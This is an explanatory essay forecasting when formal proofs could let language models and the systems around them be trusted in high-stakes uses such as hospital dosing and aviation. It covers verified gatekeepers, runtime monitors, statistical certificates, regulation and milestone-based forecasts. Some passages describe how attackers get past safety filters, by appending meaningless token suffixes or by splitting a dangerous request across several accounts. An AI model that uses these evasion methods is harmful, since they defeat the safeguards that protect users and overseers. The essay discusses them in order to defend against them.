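Verification is better suited to automation than most fields. If an agent invents a new way to bound an attention layer, a computer can test it on many networks within minutes and measure how much tighter the bounds are, so nobody has to judge whether the idea is interesting. Explanations of what a network does are harder to score automatically, though compact proofs could provide a way to do it.

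Work on the Riemann Hypothesis also weakens a common argument for long timelines, that a solution must be decades away because experts have made little progress. Mathematicians had tried for 167 years, and Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks. But Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Proofs about networks with a few thousand weights might be a similar starting point for language models, or they might depend on the networks being small.

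Work that has to wait for the outside world would speed up less. Suppose that verifying the dosing model would take people 20 years, with 15 spent on thinking and programming and five on training new models, collecting hospital data and getting approval. If AI systems did the thinking and programming ten times faster than people, the total would fall to six and a half years. If they did it a hundred times faster than people, that would save only about another 16 months.

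Automated research could also show sooner that the goal is out of reach for models trained in the ordinary way. An AI system might prove that such models have no short safety proofs, just as Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. That would be progress, but developers would then have to change how they train models, and the date would depend on whether the new models were good enough to use.

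## Could a verified system around an unverified model be enough?

A hospital doesn't need a proof about a model's weights if the model can affect patients only through a system that people can verify. Engineers can already build such a system for an infusion pump, but not for advice in ordinary language. Advice is usually tested statistically instead, on the assumption that future users will resemble those in the test.

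### A dosing plan that comes with a proof

The verified pump program from earlier limited every dose to 80 milligrams, so that a patient who clears at least half of the drug between doses never has more than 160 milligrams in the body. The limit is safe but crude, because it applies even when the patient has none of the drug in the body. If that patient clears half of the drug between doses, the amount in the body is 80 milligrams after the first dose, 120 after the second and 140 after the third, and the infection may get worse in the meantime. Doctors often give a larger first dose to avoid this delay, but the program would block it.

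A proof-checked output is more flexible. The model proposes a whole course of treatment and writes next to each dose the most that could then be in the body:

| Dose | Amount (mg) | Claimed maximum in the body (mg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | 80 | 160 |

A small program checks that each maximum is at least the new dose plus half the previous maximum, and that none is above 160. This check doesn't depend on how the model chose the plan. If the model had proposed 100 milligrams for the second dose, the maximum would have been 180, and the program would have rejected the plan. Under the same assumptions, the accepted plan is as safe as the fixed limit, and it reaches the full level immediately.

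Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a much more ambitious version for the British funding agency ARIA. In his "gatekeeper" design, AI systems help experts write a world model and a specification, search for proofs, and train a network that is easier to verify. A formally verified proof checker then checks the results. In the 2026 revision of that proposal, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests that the proof could rest on a "neural certificate", a small trained network that serves the same purpose as the energy formula in the earlier spring example. Finding such a certificate may be hard, but checking it should take far less computation. The checker would still have to verify a network, but that network could be much smaller than the model that proposed the plan.

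### Too slow to compete?

Critics expect customers to prefer a model that simply answers over one that must first prove its answer safe. One drawback of requiring proof is that the checker rejects some answers. If it rejected 30 percent of the dosing model's plans and each new attempt were independent, the model would need 1.4 attempts on average, and its first five attempts would all fail in about one case in 400. A doctor could handle those cases. If the model instead failed repeatedly on the same difficult patients, doctors would have much more work.

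Proofs also need maintenance. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, recalls that when the seL4 team added one feature to their verified kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year. At Amazon Web Services, small edits to one part of a program written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, could make the proof of an apparently unrelated part fail. Engineers on Amazon's verified authorization engine reported that this sometimes delayed releases.

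Amazon verified the engine anyway. It decides who may access what on Amazon's cloud, about a billion times a second, and the company's engineers reported in 2025 that the verified version was about three times as fast as the old one, because the proofs let them optimise the code with less fear of breaking it. This is good evidence that a company will pay for proofs when errors are expensive, though the engine is ordinary software with a clear specification. Donaldson also expects AI systems to take over much of the proof repair, which would make maintenance cheaper.

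Dalrymple answered the critics with a calculation about the whole AI industry. He assumed that developers might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if the research took less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. He put the prevailing view in 2024 at 30 years and 3 percent, and hoped the true figures would be 10 years and 20 percent. In that case, each developer would do best by cooperating as long as the others did too. But these figures are assumptions, and a developer giving up 80 percent of the value would need to be very sure that its competitors would also cooperate.

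ARIA no longer relies on such an agreement. Ammann writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. So far, the critics have therefore been largely right about the industry as a whole. Their objection is weaker for a hospital, which can refuse to connect a pump to any model that lacks a checker. If the regulator requires every hospital to do the same, none is at a disadvantage.

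### What became of ARIA's plan

The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's public web page, *Safeguarded AI*. Work began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple originally aimed to demonstrate an AI system with quantitative safety guarantees that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field. Full use in that field had to be worth billions of pounds, as it would be in balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

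The part most relevant to neural networks was a planned £18 million award to a single non-profit to develop the machine learning, including ways to turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify. ARIA (2025) set an application deadline of 1 October 2025 for work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. It then cancelled the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had advanced faster than he expected. He thought many of the necessary capabilities would soon appear without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

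ARIA moved the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. It also dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. One reason ARIA gives is that AI progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. By December 2026, an updated version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invited teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, with another team attacking the results.

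One of the funded projects, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. Donaldson, who works on it at Imperial College London, points out that this software has an unusually clear specification, because a language model is a mathematical function. The software takes many shortcuts, such as processing several customers' requests together and reusing earlier work when two prompts start the same way. The team will have to prove that these shortcuts don't change what the software computes, and define how much rounding error is allowed. If they succeed, the hospital would have verified infrastructure, but the model could still recommend an overdose.

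If ARIA succeeds by the end of 2027, that would therefore be only weak evidence that anyone is close to a proof about a language model's weights. ARIA's cancellation of the machine-learning work is weak evidence that such a proof is far off, because ARIA cancelled the work before anyone had tried it.

### A simple controller in reserve

Aviation engineers can use a controller that they can't verify by adding a monitor and a simple backup controller. The monitor switches control to the backup before the complex controller can cause an accident. This is called runtime assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general design for it in 2001. His example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the older, well-understood control rules of the 747. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have had a system that takes over from the pilot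 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

Suppose a neural network steers an aircraft on the ground towards a line it must not cross. The brakes can slow the aircraft by at least 2 metres per second every second, and the engines can speed it up by at most 1. At speed v, the aircraft needs v²/4 metres to stop. The monitor checks the speed and the distance d to the line every half second, and lets the network continue only if

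d ≥ (0.5v + 0.125) + (v + 0.5)²/4

The first bracket is the farthest the aircraft can travel before the next check, and the last term is the distance it would then need to stop. At 10 metres per second, the total is 32.7 metres. If there is less room than that, the backup controller brakes.

The proof has two cases. If the aircraft has room to stop at one check and the monitor leaves the network in charge, the rule guarantees that it will still have room at the next check, even at full throttle. If the monitor switches to the backup instead, the aircraft brakes while it still has room to stop. An aircraft that starts with enough room therefore never crosses the line, however large or unreliable the network is.

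The safety guarantee depends on the assumptions about brakes and sensors. On ice that reduces braking to 0.5 metres per second every second, the monitor would have to step in at about 115 metres. If the monitor gets its distance from the same network that steers, a single error can make both the steering and the monitor fail, so the engineers again need a proof about the network. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup has to keep it safe in the air, which makes the backup more complicated to build and verify.

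### Text has no braking distance

The aircraft example works because engineers can measure how close the aircraft is to an accident, and because braking is safe. A chatbot that advises a patient with chest pain has neither advantage. Nobody can calculate how many words the chatbot is from causing harm, since "take two tablets" can be good or deadly advice depending on the next few words. The monitor could hold back the answer until it is complete, but would still need a definition of harmful advice.

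In practice, the monitor is usually another neural network that classifies text. Engineers could prove that patients never see an answer the classifier rejects, but this is useful only if the classifier is right. Replacing rejected answers with a fixed message telling the patient to see a doctor could delay urgent treatment. A malicious user can also split a request for a dangerous procedure into ten harmless-looking parts, perhaps sent from ten different accounts.

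The system around the model can limit how much data is sent and how fast, regardless of what the data means. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends work on verified networks that cap how much data an AI agent can upload, and on verified limits to how fast agents can pass information to each other. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so stealing it over a connection limited to 1 gigabyte a day would take about five and a half years. But instructions for making a weapon might fit into 10 kilobytes, and the same limit would let through 100,000 such texts a day.

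RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies this idea to whole buildings. The design separates a data centre into zones, connects some of them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and uses formally verified protocols for communication between zones. RAND thinks such centres could be built today with proven technology, and recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. Most businesses wouldn't accept their limited outside connections and fixed software. The centres are designed to protect the model from theft and tampering, so they do little to stop a model that hasn't been tampered with from giving a patient bad advice.

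There is practical evidence that verified barriers can contain unverified software. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, attackers who already controlled one unverified part of a vehicle's software could not reach the rest. Ammann notes that the verified parts withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. A language model could replace the unverified part, as long as it acts only through commands the barrier can check.

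### How attackers and new patients get past a certificate

For everything that a barrier can't check, developers mostly depend on statistical certificates. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes one for the truth of an answer. The method splits the answer into separate claims, scores how confident the model is in each, and deletes those below a threshold. The threshold is set just high enough that, say, 90 percent of a set of human-checked sample answers contain no remaining errors. The guarantee then applies to new answers drawn from the same distribution. In the paper's experiments, the method could guarantee 80 to 90 percent correctness while keeping most of the original text. That might be good enough for a first draft, but one wrong answer in ten is far too many for an unattended medical device.

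These certificates are sensitive to changes in who uses the model. Take the hospital's earlier certificate, which used 3,000 of last year's records to put the overdose rate below 0.1 percent. If 5 percent of next year's patients are children, and last year's records contained none, the certificate is consistent with an overdose for every child, and the overall rate could be as high as

0.95 × 0.1% + 5% ≈ 5.1%

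The hospital can plan for smaller changes. If it can show that no kind of record will become more than ten times as common, the overdose rate can rise at most tenfold, to 1 percent.

Attackers are harder to plan for because they choose their inputs. If a model fails once in 1,000 ordinary requests, an attacker who repeats such requests 3,000 times has about a 95 percent chance of causing at least one failure, by the arithmetic behind the 3/<em>n</em> rule. An attacker who looks for unusual prompts may need far fewer attempts. Dalrymple adds that customers build language models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which creates many more situations than any test can cover.

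Each bound that Wadhwa and colleagues computed holds for only one exact prompt, whoever sends it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) covers more of what an attacker might do. Some attacks add a string of apparently meaningless tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The paper's method deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on every version. If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method was guaranteed to detect 92 percent of harmful requests, and it correctly passed 94 percent of harmless ones.

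This takes 21 runs of the filter. If an attacker can insert up to three tokens anywhere in a 100-token request, the method has to check about 182,000 versions. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who rewords the request, and it can only be as good as the filter, which is an unverified network.

A certificate is also useless if the supplier tests one model and then runs a cheaper one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that can detect this by producing a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. For a reply to a 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, the proof is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds. But the supplier needs about 72 times as much computing per chip as for an ordinary reply, which might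 be acceptable for a few hundred important decisions a day. Anthropic also doesn't promise that the published protocol, its formal version in Lean and the program itself all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation has the strictest numerical targets of the industries that might use such models. American and European rules for large aircraft require that failures which would cause a crash happen less than once per billion flight hours on average. Failures that seriously endanger the people on board but don't usually cause a crash must happen less than once per ten million flight hours.

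Aviation regulators judge software by how it was developed rather than by a measured failure rate, because the acceptable rate is too low to confirm by testing. The main standard, DO-178C, requires more checks when a failure would be more dangerous. Among other things, developers must trace the code back to written requirements. Since 2011, a supplement called DO-333 has let them replace some tests with formal proofs, but it doesn't require them to.

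Developers can't trace a network's weights back to requirements in this way, so the European regulator, EASA, is developing a different approach called learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks developers to justify their training data, the conditions in which the system will work, and how well the model handles new inputs. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, not those that act on their own, and assumes that the model stops learning before it goes into service. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal guidance based on this work. A joint group from the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been working on an industry standard since 2019. These efforts were designed with narrow networks in mind, such as one that recognises a runway, and none of them gives an airline a way to certify a general language model for a critical task.

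EASA takes formal methods seriously. In 2023 it published a study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that tried them on a neural network for estimating how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. The study examined properties such as whether small changes in the sensor readings could cause large changes in the estimate. So a proof can support an application for approval, but it is one kind of evidence among several.

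Runtime assurance may be a more realistic way to meet the targets. Suppose a network leaves its safe region once in 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor and backup fail to rescue the aircraft one time in a million. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft crashes for this reason once in a billion flight hours. Engineers could show the network's failure rate with about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure. They would need much stronger evidence for the monitor and backup, but those can be simple enough to verify formally. The calculation is wrong if the same broken sensor gives bad data to both the network and the monitor, so engineers also have to show that the failures are independent.

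### An argument with evidence, for a pump

Medical regulators have less strict numerical requirements. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI. Most reached the market because the manufacturer showed, usually with test data, that they were substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA didn't require a formal proof for any of them.

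For infusion pumps, its guidance since 2014 has recommended a safety assurance case, a structured argument that the device is safe enough, with evidence for every step. A proof that the pump never exceeds its dose limit would fit well into such an argument. The manufacturer would still need other evidence that the limit is right, that nurses understand the display and that the pump delivers the dose its software specifies.

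The FDA also lets manufacturers get approval in advance for planned changes to an AI model. A verified surrounding system could make that approval easier to get, because the proof of the pump's limit doesn't depend on the model. The manufacturer could then focus its tests of a new version on whether patients get enough of the drug.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), which looks at the whole field, doesn't advocate that the public broadly trust safety-critical systems that use machine learning. The committee thinks public trust has to come from keeping people informed about the risks and benefits, with support from standards and regulation. The first research gap listed in the chapter on data is the need for better tools to specify and collect the data a machine-learning component requires. Without such a specification, a hospital can't tell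 whether a statistical certificate covers its patients.

### Two years for Astrée, about thirteen for CompCert

Industries can take a long time to adopt a proof tool, even after it works. Astrée and CompCert, two of the best-known successes, have very different histories.

In 2001, French researchers began developing Astrée, a program that checks C code for errors such as dividing by zero or writing outside an array. In 2003 it proved that the 132,000 lines of C in the Airbus A340's main flight-control software had no such errors. The analysis took less than two hours on an ordinary computer. The researchers then extended Astrée to the software of the A380, which first flew in 2005.

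Xavier Leroy and his colleagues started work on the CompCert compiler around 2005. According to Donaldson, it has 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, of which about 6,000 are the compiler and 32,000 are the proof that it is correct. In 2011, researchers who tested compilers with random programs found errors in the core of every other compiler they tried, but none in the verified parts of CompCert after six years of computer time. By then, Airbus engineers were experimenting with CompCert. One of the first well-documented critical uses came only around 2018, when the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen used it for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power plants.

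Astrée had several advantages. Its developers adapted it to one family of programs, which Airbus had written in a simple and regular style, and the property was easy to specify. Airbus could also run it on existing code without changing how it built the software. But CompCert replaces a tool that everything else depends on, so a company that adopts it has to requalify part of its development process, which takes time however good the proof is.

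A verifier that a hospital could run on its existing dosing model would resemble Astrée. A new type of language model designed to make proofs possible would be more like CompCert, because suppliers would have to replace their current models and once again show that their models work. Easier proofs would have saved only some of those thirteen years.

### Does any law ask for a proof?

The main AI laws don't require the model itself to be formally verified. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and suppliers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Under the Act, suppliers can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, which would fit a pump with a verified limit or an aircraft with a backup controller. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish a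 safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide most of its technical content.

The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written for themselves rely on safeguards, tests for dangerous capabilities and written assessments of the remaining risk. None requires a formal proof about a model's behaviour before release. A developer with such a proof could use it as evidence, but today would gain little legal advantage over a competitor with good test results.

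## Which results would change the forecast, and by how much?

A proof about the dosing model would change little if no regulator let the hospital rely on it, or if the verified model gave poor advice. A forecast about high-stakes use therefore has to cover regulation and the quality of the model's advice as well as the mathematics. Estimating each of these separately shows where an optimist and a sceptic disagree, and which results should change their minds.

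### Five stages

Suppose the claim is that, by the end of a certain year, at least one hospital uses a language model with a billion or more weights to set doses without a pharmacist checking each one, and that a machine-checked proof shows the model never exceeds the ceiling for any record on the twelve-question form. Five things have to happen by then:

- Specification (S): hospitals accept a formal statement of the dose rules.
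- Method (M): someone can prove that a model of this size, treated as a mathematical function, obeys those rules.
- Arithmetic (A): the proof also covers the rounding and software on the hospital's computer.
- Capability (C): the verified model is still good enough to be worth using.
- Regulator (R): a regulator allows the hospital to rely on it.

The probability of all five is

P(S) × P(M given S) × P(A given S, M) × P(C given S, M, A) × P(R given S, M, A, C)

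Each factor is the chance that a stage succeeds in a world where the earlier ones already have. It would be easier to estimate the five chances separately and multiply them, but the answer could be badly wrong, because the same causes affect several stages. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI systems soon automate most research. If they do, each stage has a 90 percent chance of success, and otherwise each has 20 percent. Taken alone, every stage then has a 41 percent chance, and 0.41^5 is about 1.2 percent. The correct figure is

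0.3 × 0.9^5 + 0.7 × 0.2^5 ≈ 17.7%

which is 15 times higher.

Success at one stage can also make success at another less likely. For example, if the only proof method that works requires training models with very tight limits on their weights, its success makes a loss of capability more likely.

### A proof about the weights

The numbers below are illustrative, and none of the forecasters discussed so far has endorsed them. Each number is conditional on the success of the stages above it.

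| Stage | Optimist, 2030 | Sceptic, 2030 | Optimist, 2040 | Sceptic, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 90% | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| Method | 25% | 1% | 70% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 80% | 60% | 95% | 80% |
| Capability | 70% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Regulator | 30% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| All five | 3.8% | 0.02% | 40% | 1.3% |

The optimist expects AI systems to invent much better proof methods, while the sceptic thinks short proofs about capable models probably don't exist. Even the sceptic gives an 80 percent chance of handling the arithmetic, because that estimate applies only if someone has already verified a billion-weight model, and people who could do that could probably handle rounding too.

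The forecast multiplies the stages' probabilities, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, and the most important is the one people disagree about most. For 2040 this is the method. If the sceptic adopted only the optimist's 70 percent for the method, the sceptic's forecast would rise from 1.3 to 11 percent. Adopting only the optimist's number for either capability or the regulator would raise it to 2 percent, and for either specification or arithmetic to 1.5 percent.

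Even the optimist gives this target little chance by 2030. If a suitable proof method were certain to exist by then, the forecast would still be only 15 percent, mainly because the regulator would have little time.

The sceptic shouldn't take 0.02 percent too literally, because giving the optimist's whole column a 1 percent chance of being right would roughly triple it.

### A verified surrounding system

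Now suppose the hospital needs a machine-checked proof only for the program between the model and the pump, not for the model itself. The proof shows that, under stated assumptions, the amount of the drug in the body stays below a limit. The method now has to handle only that program. "Arithmetic" now means the compiled software on the pump, and "capability" means that patients still get enough of the drug. These inputs are illustrations too.

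| Stage | Optimist, 2030 | Sceptic, 2030 | Optimist, 2040 | Sceptic, 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 95% | 80% | 99% | 90% |
| Method | 98% | 90% | 99% | 97% |
| Arithmetic | 90% | 70% | 98% | 90% |
| Capability | 90% | 50% | 95% | 70% |
| Regulator | 60% | 25% | 95% | 70% |
| All five | 45% | 6.3% | 87% | 38% |

The numbers for the method are high because engineers already have suitable tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports monitors that check a rule in milliseconds while an agent runs, and others that warn of a violation tens of seconds in advance. It lists three unsolved problems: translating ordinary language into formal rules, reducing the overhead of verification, and scaling to larger systems.

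The regulator stage matters most to the 2030 forecast. If the sceptic used the optimist's number for that stage, the sceptic's forecast would rise from 6.3 to 15 percent. Using the optimist's number for the method instead would raise it only to 6.9 percent. For 2040, the regulator and capability stages matter equally. News about neural-network verifiers therefore hardly matters for this target, though it should greatly affect a forecast about the weights.

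### How much a result should count

The simplest way to update a forecast is with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A result multiplies the odds by

(chance of seeing the result if the stage will succeed) / (chance of seeing it if the stage will fail)

A proof that a model the size of GPT-2 has a useful level of accuracy over a huge set of texts would raise the whole forecast from 1.3 to 5.5 percent. This assumes that the chance of seeing such a proof by the end of 2032 is 60 percent if a method for billion-weight models will exist by 2040, and 10 percent if not. The proof would therefore multiply the odds of such a method by six, raising the sceptic's probability for it from 8 to 34 percent.

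If 2032 ends without the proof, the odds are multiplied by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and the sceptic's forecast falls to 0.6 percent. An optimist who would have raised their forecast after a proof has to lower it in the same way when the proof doesn't arrive.

A good milestone should therefore have a reasonable chance of going either way. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues used this idea in *Conditional Trees* to choose questions about AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with excellent general forecasting records) and collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views. They then used conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters to calculate how informative each question was about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The same method would give better numbers for verified AI than the guesses below.

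### Ten milestones

The last column gives the suggested change in the odds of reaching each stage by 2040 if the result arrives by about 2032. A result in 2039 should change the odds much less because little time would be left.

| Result | Pass condition | Stage | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy proof at GPT-2 size | The model has at least 124 million weights and predicts web text as well as GPT-2. Outsiders choose a program that can generate over 10^30 texts. A checked proof puts accuracy over all of them at no less than half the measured figure. | Method | × 6 |
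| Proofs that scale | For one task, four or more models range from 1 million to 1 billion weights. The largest needs at most 1,000 times as much computing to verify as the smallest, and every proof puts the failure rate below 1%. | Method | × 10 |
| Synonym proof | For 50 of 100 sentences chosen by outsiders, a strict proof shows that no combination of synonyms, out of at least 10^12, changes the likeliest next token of a GPT-2-sized model. | Method | × 2 |
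| Proved attention program | A checked proof covers the attention program that a popular AI library installs by default. It limits the rounding error for every permitted input on one type of AI chip. | Arithmetic | × 3 |
| Shared dose rules | Three hospitals with different suppliers adopt the same formal rules, which would have blocked 95% of the overdoses in their past incident files. | Specification | × 3 |
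| Small loss of capability | A transformer with over 100 million weights has a proved Lipschitz bound below 1,000. It predicts web text within 2 percentage points of an ordinary model trained on the same text. | Capability and method | × 3 each |
| Accepted proof | A national regulator approves a product with a learned component whose failure could kill. The published decision names a formal proof that replaced some tests. | Regulator | × 4 |
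| Hardness theorem | A refereed paper proves, from a standard conjecture, that ordinary training usually produces networks with no short proof of a useful safety property. | Method | ÷ 5 |
| Broken proof | Outsiders make a system violate a property that its published proof covers, on the exact software, chip and inputs named in the proof. | Arithmetic | ÷ 3 |
| Withdrawn device | A regulator withdraws a device because its proved software allowed a dose that harmed a patient. | Specification and regulator | ÷ 2 each |

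These updates overlap. If one new technique produces both the accuracy proof and the synonym proof, multiplying the odds by 12 would count much of the evidence twice.

The accuracy proof would be what *Evaluating Explanations* calls a compact proof, and it would cover far too many texts to test one by one. A guarantee of half the measured accuracy would be far too low for a hospital, but it would show that proof methods can establish something useful about a whole language model.

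*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how far away this is. Until now, someone had to write a compact proof by hand for every model and task. The paper outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the numbers in many of a model's layers using one shared set of features. The proof then limits the error of this description layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

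If each layer can at most double the error it receives (a Lipschitz bound of 2) and adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error after the 12 layers of the smallest GPT-2 is about 41. The method gives useful bounds for a single feed-forward layer, but its bounds for a whole model are too loose to be useful. These bounds may be improvable, because much of the error each layer adds arises when several features act on the same neuron. In tests on a model with 33 million weights, extra training raised the strongest feature's average share from 30 to 60 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy in the description.

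For the synonym proof, Ladner and Althoff suggest verifying GPT-2 one block at a time. Each proof would show that every input in one block's box leads to an output in the next block's box, and together the proofs would cover the whole model. At layer 6, the boxes they used were about five times too small. They propose retraining blocks to tighten the bounds. Retraining reduced the proved error limit by about 90 percent for a network that explains one of GPT-2's layers, but retraining GPT-2 itself could be harder. Some retraining is probably necessary, though, because a single synonym often changes GPT-2's next token.

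The pass conditions require a proof about a whole model because proofs about its parts may not combine. Zhang and colleagues found that one attention head passed on all 60 prompts when tested alone. When they tested it together with another head that earlier researchers had given the same role, the pair passed on only one prompt under the same small changes.

A proof method that scales to large models should change the forecast most, because a trillion-weight model is far beyond what anyone can verify. Suppose verifying a million-weight model takes one chip a minute. If the work grows in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would take that chip 1.9 years, or about a day with 700 chips. If the work grows with the square of the number of weights, it would take one chip 1.9 million years.

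The shared dose rules must pass a test against real overdoses because a proof checker can't detect a missing rule. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a survey of ways to check language models' reasoning, finds this weakness even in the most rigorous method it covers, in which Lean checks proofs of statements the model wrote itself.

A hardness theorem would lower the optimist's 2040 forecast for the weights from 40 to 18 percent, or lower it further if models trained in other ways were less capable.

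The same result can change the forecast much more for one target than for the other. An accepted proof would raise the sceptic's 2040 forecast for the weights from 1.3 to only 2 percent. If the proof arrived early enough to justify the same update for 2030, it would raise the sceptic's forecast for the surrounding system from 6.3 to 14 percent. If a device were withdrawn, the optimist's 2030 forecast for the surrounding system could fall from 45 to 31 percent.

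### Challenges without deadlines

Tegmark and Omohundro ended their 2023 paper with 13 challenge problems. None has a date, and most have no clear pass condition. Five are about hardware, sensors or networks of devices, such as proving that a machine will detect every physically possible form of tampering. Solving these would help with verified infrastructure. Others involve quantum computing and the design of laws and institutions.

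The challenge most relevant to the weights is a set of tests for mechanistic interpretability. Researchers would train networks on data from known programs, such as a sorting algorithm, and others would try to recover the program from the network alone. This would be a good milestone if it had a numerical target, such as recovering correct programs from 90 of 100 networks new to the solvers. Meeting it should change the forecast only slightly unless the networks did something closer to language, because earlier successes already involved tidy networks with simple tasks.

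Another challenge is to prove that undesirable outcomes have probabilities below stated limits. Such proofs suit models that sample their answers. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the challenge for probabilistic programs, which are written to make such reasoning possible, so a success would not show that the same methods work on trained weights.

They also reply to people who expect full automation of program-writing and verification to take decades, pointing out that a few years before GPT-4, most AI researchers thought its abilities were decades away. That is a good reason for sceptics to avoid probabilities very close to zero. But GPT-4 showed that a network could learn certain skills, while the method stage also depends on whether short proofs exist.

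The International AI Safety Report (2026), written by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from over 100 experts, discusses formal verification briefly and sets no milestones for it. The report notes that formal verification has "seen little use to date in production systems", whereas almost all leading models undergo adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks. Wider use in production could be a helpful indicator of progress in verifying the systems around a model, but it would be weak evidence of progress in verifying the weights, because a company could start using proofs about ordinary code tomorrow.

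*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current methods can't give strong assurance about how the most advanced systems will behave. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, and Tegmark was on the steering committee. The report recommends research on proofs about AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures that contain the model. It also mentions turning learned algorithms into code, modelling how AI systems affect their surroundings, and building systems from smaller verified parts.

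This is much more cautious than the "soon" in Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, although a document with so many contributors may not match any one person's view. Both lists mostly cover work other than proving something directly about a large model's weights. If people completed most of this research, forecasts for verified systems around the model should rise a lot, while the sceptic's 8 percent forecast for the method might barely change.

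### What money and demand can change

A large programme could pay for better specifications, proofs about deployed software and the trials that regulators need. If it halved the chance of failure that the sceptic assigns to each of these three stages, the 2030 forecast for the surrounding system would rise from 6.3 to 22 percent. The same change would raise the 2040 forecast for the weights only from 1.3 to 2.4 percent, because the method would still have an 8 percent chance of success.

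Money can help with the method too, by paying for researchers to try more ideas and for AI systems to search for proofs. Donaldson notes that only people with access to the best models can use AI to write proofs at scale, and that the computing is expensive. Funding could give university groups the same access as large companies. Prizes for the milestones above would also attract people who wouldn't otherwise work on verification. A prize that nobody won would be more informative than a milestone missed because nobody tried to reach it, as could happen with the lock wager.

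Demand for a verified model depends mostly on its capability and on regulation. A hospital that can choose any model will probably reject a verified one that gives worse advice. If the law banned unverified models from setting doses, the hospital's only alternative would be to use no model, so it might accept the verified one. Tegmark and Omohundro make a similar argument by comparison with medicine, where companies pay for clinical trials because they can't sell a drug without them. They argue that a legal requirement for proofs could lead to comparable investment in verification.

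Better methods may also go unused without such pressure. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with methods that already existed, but lacked strong enough incentives to adopt them. A serious accident could quickly strengthen those incentives. It could also lead regulators to ban language models from high-stakes work, which would delay verified use even if research sped up.

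Neither funding nor demand can make a false statement provable or compensate for proofs that grow exponentially with the size of the network. If every added layer doubled the work, a budget a thousand times larger would pay for only about ten more layers.
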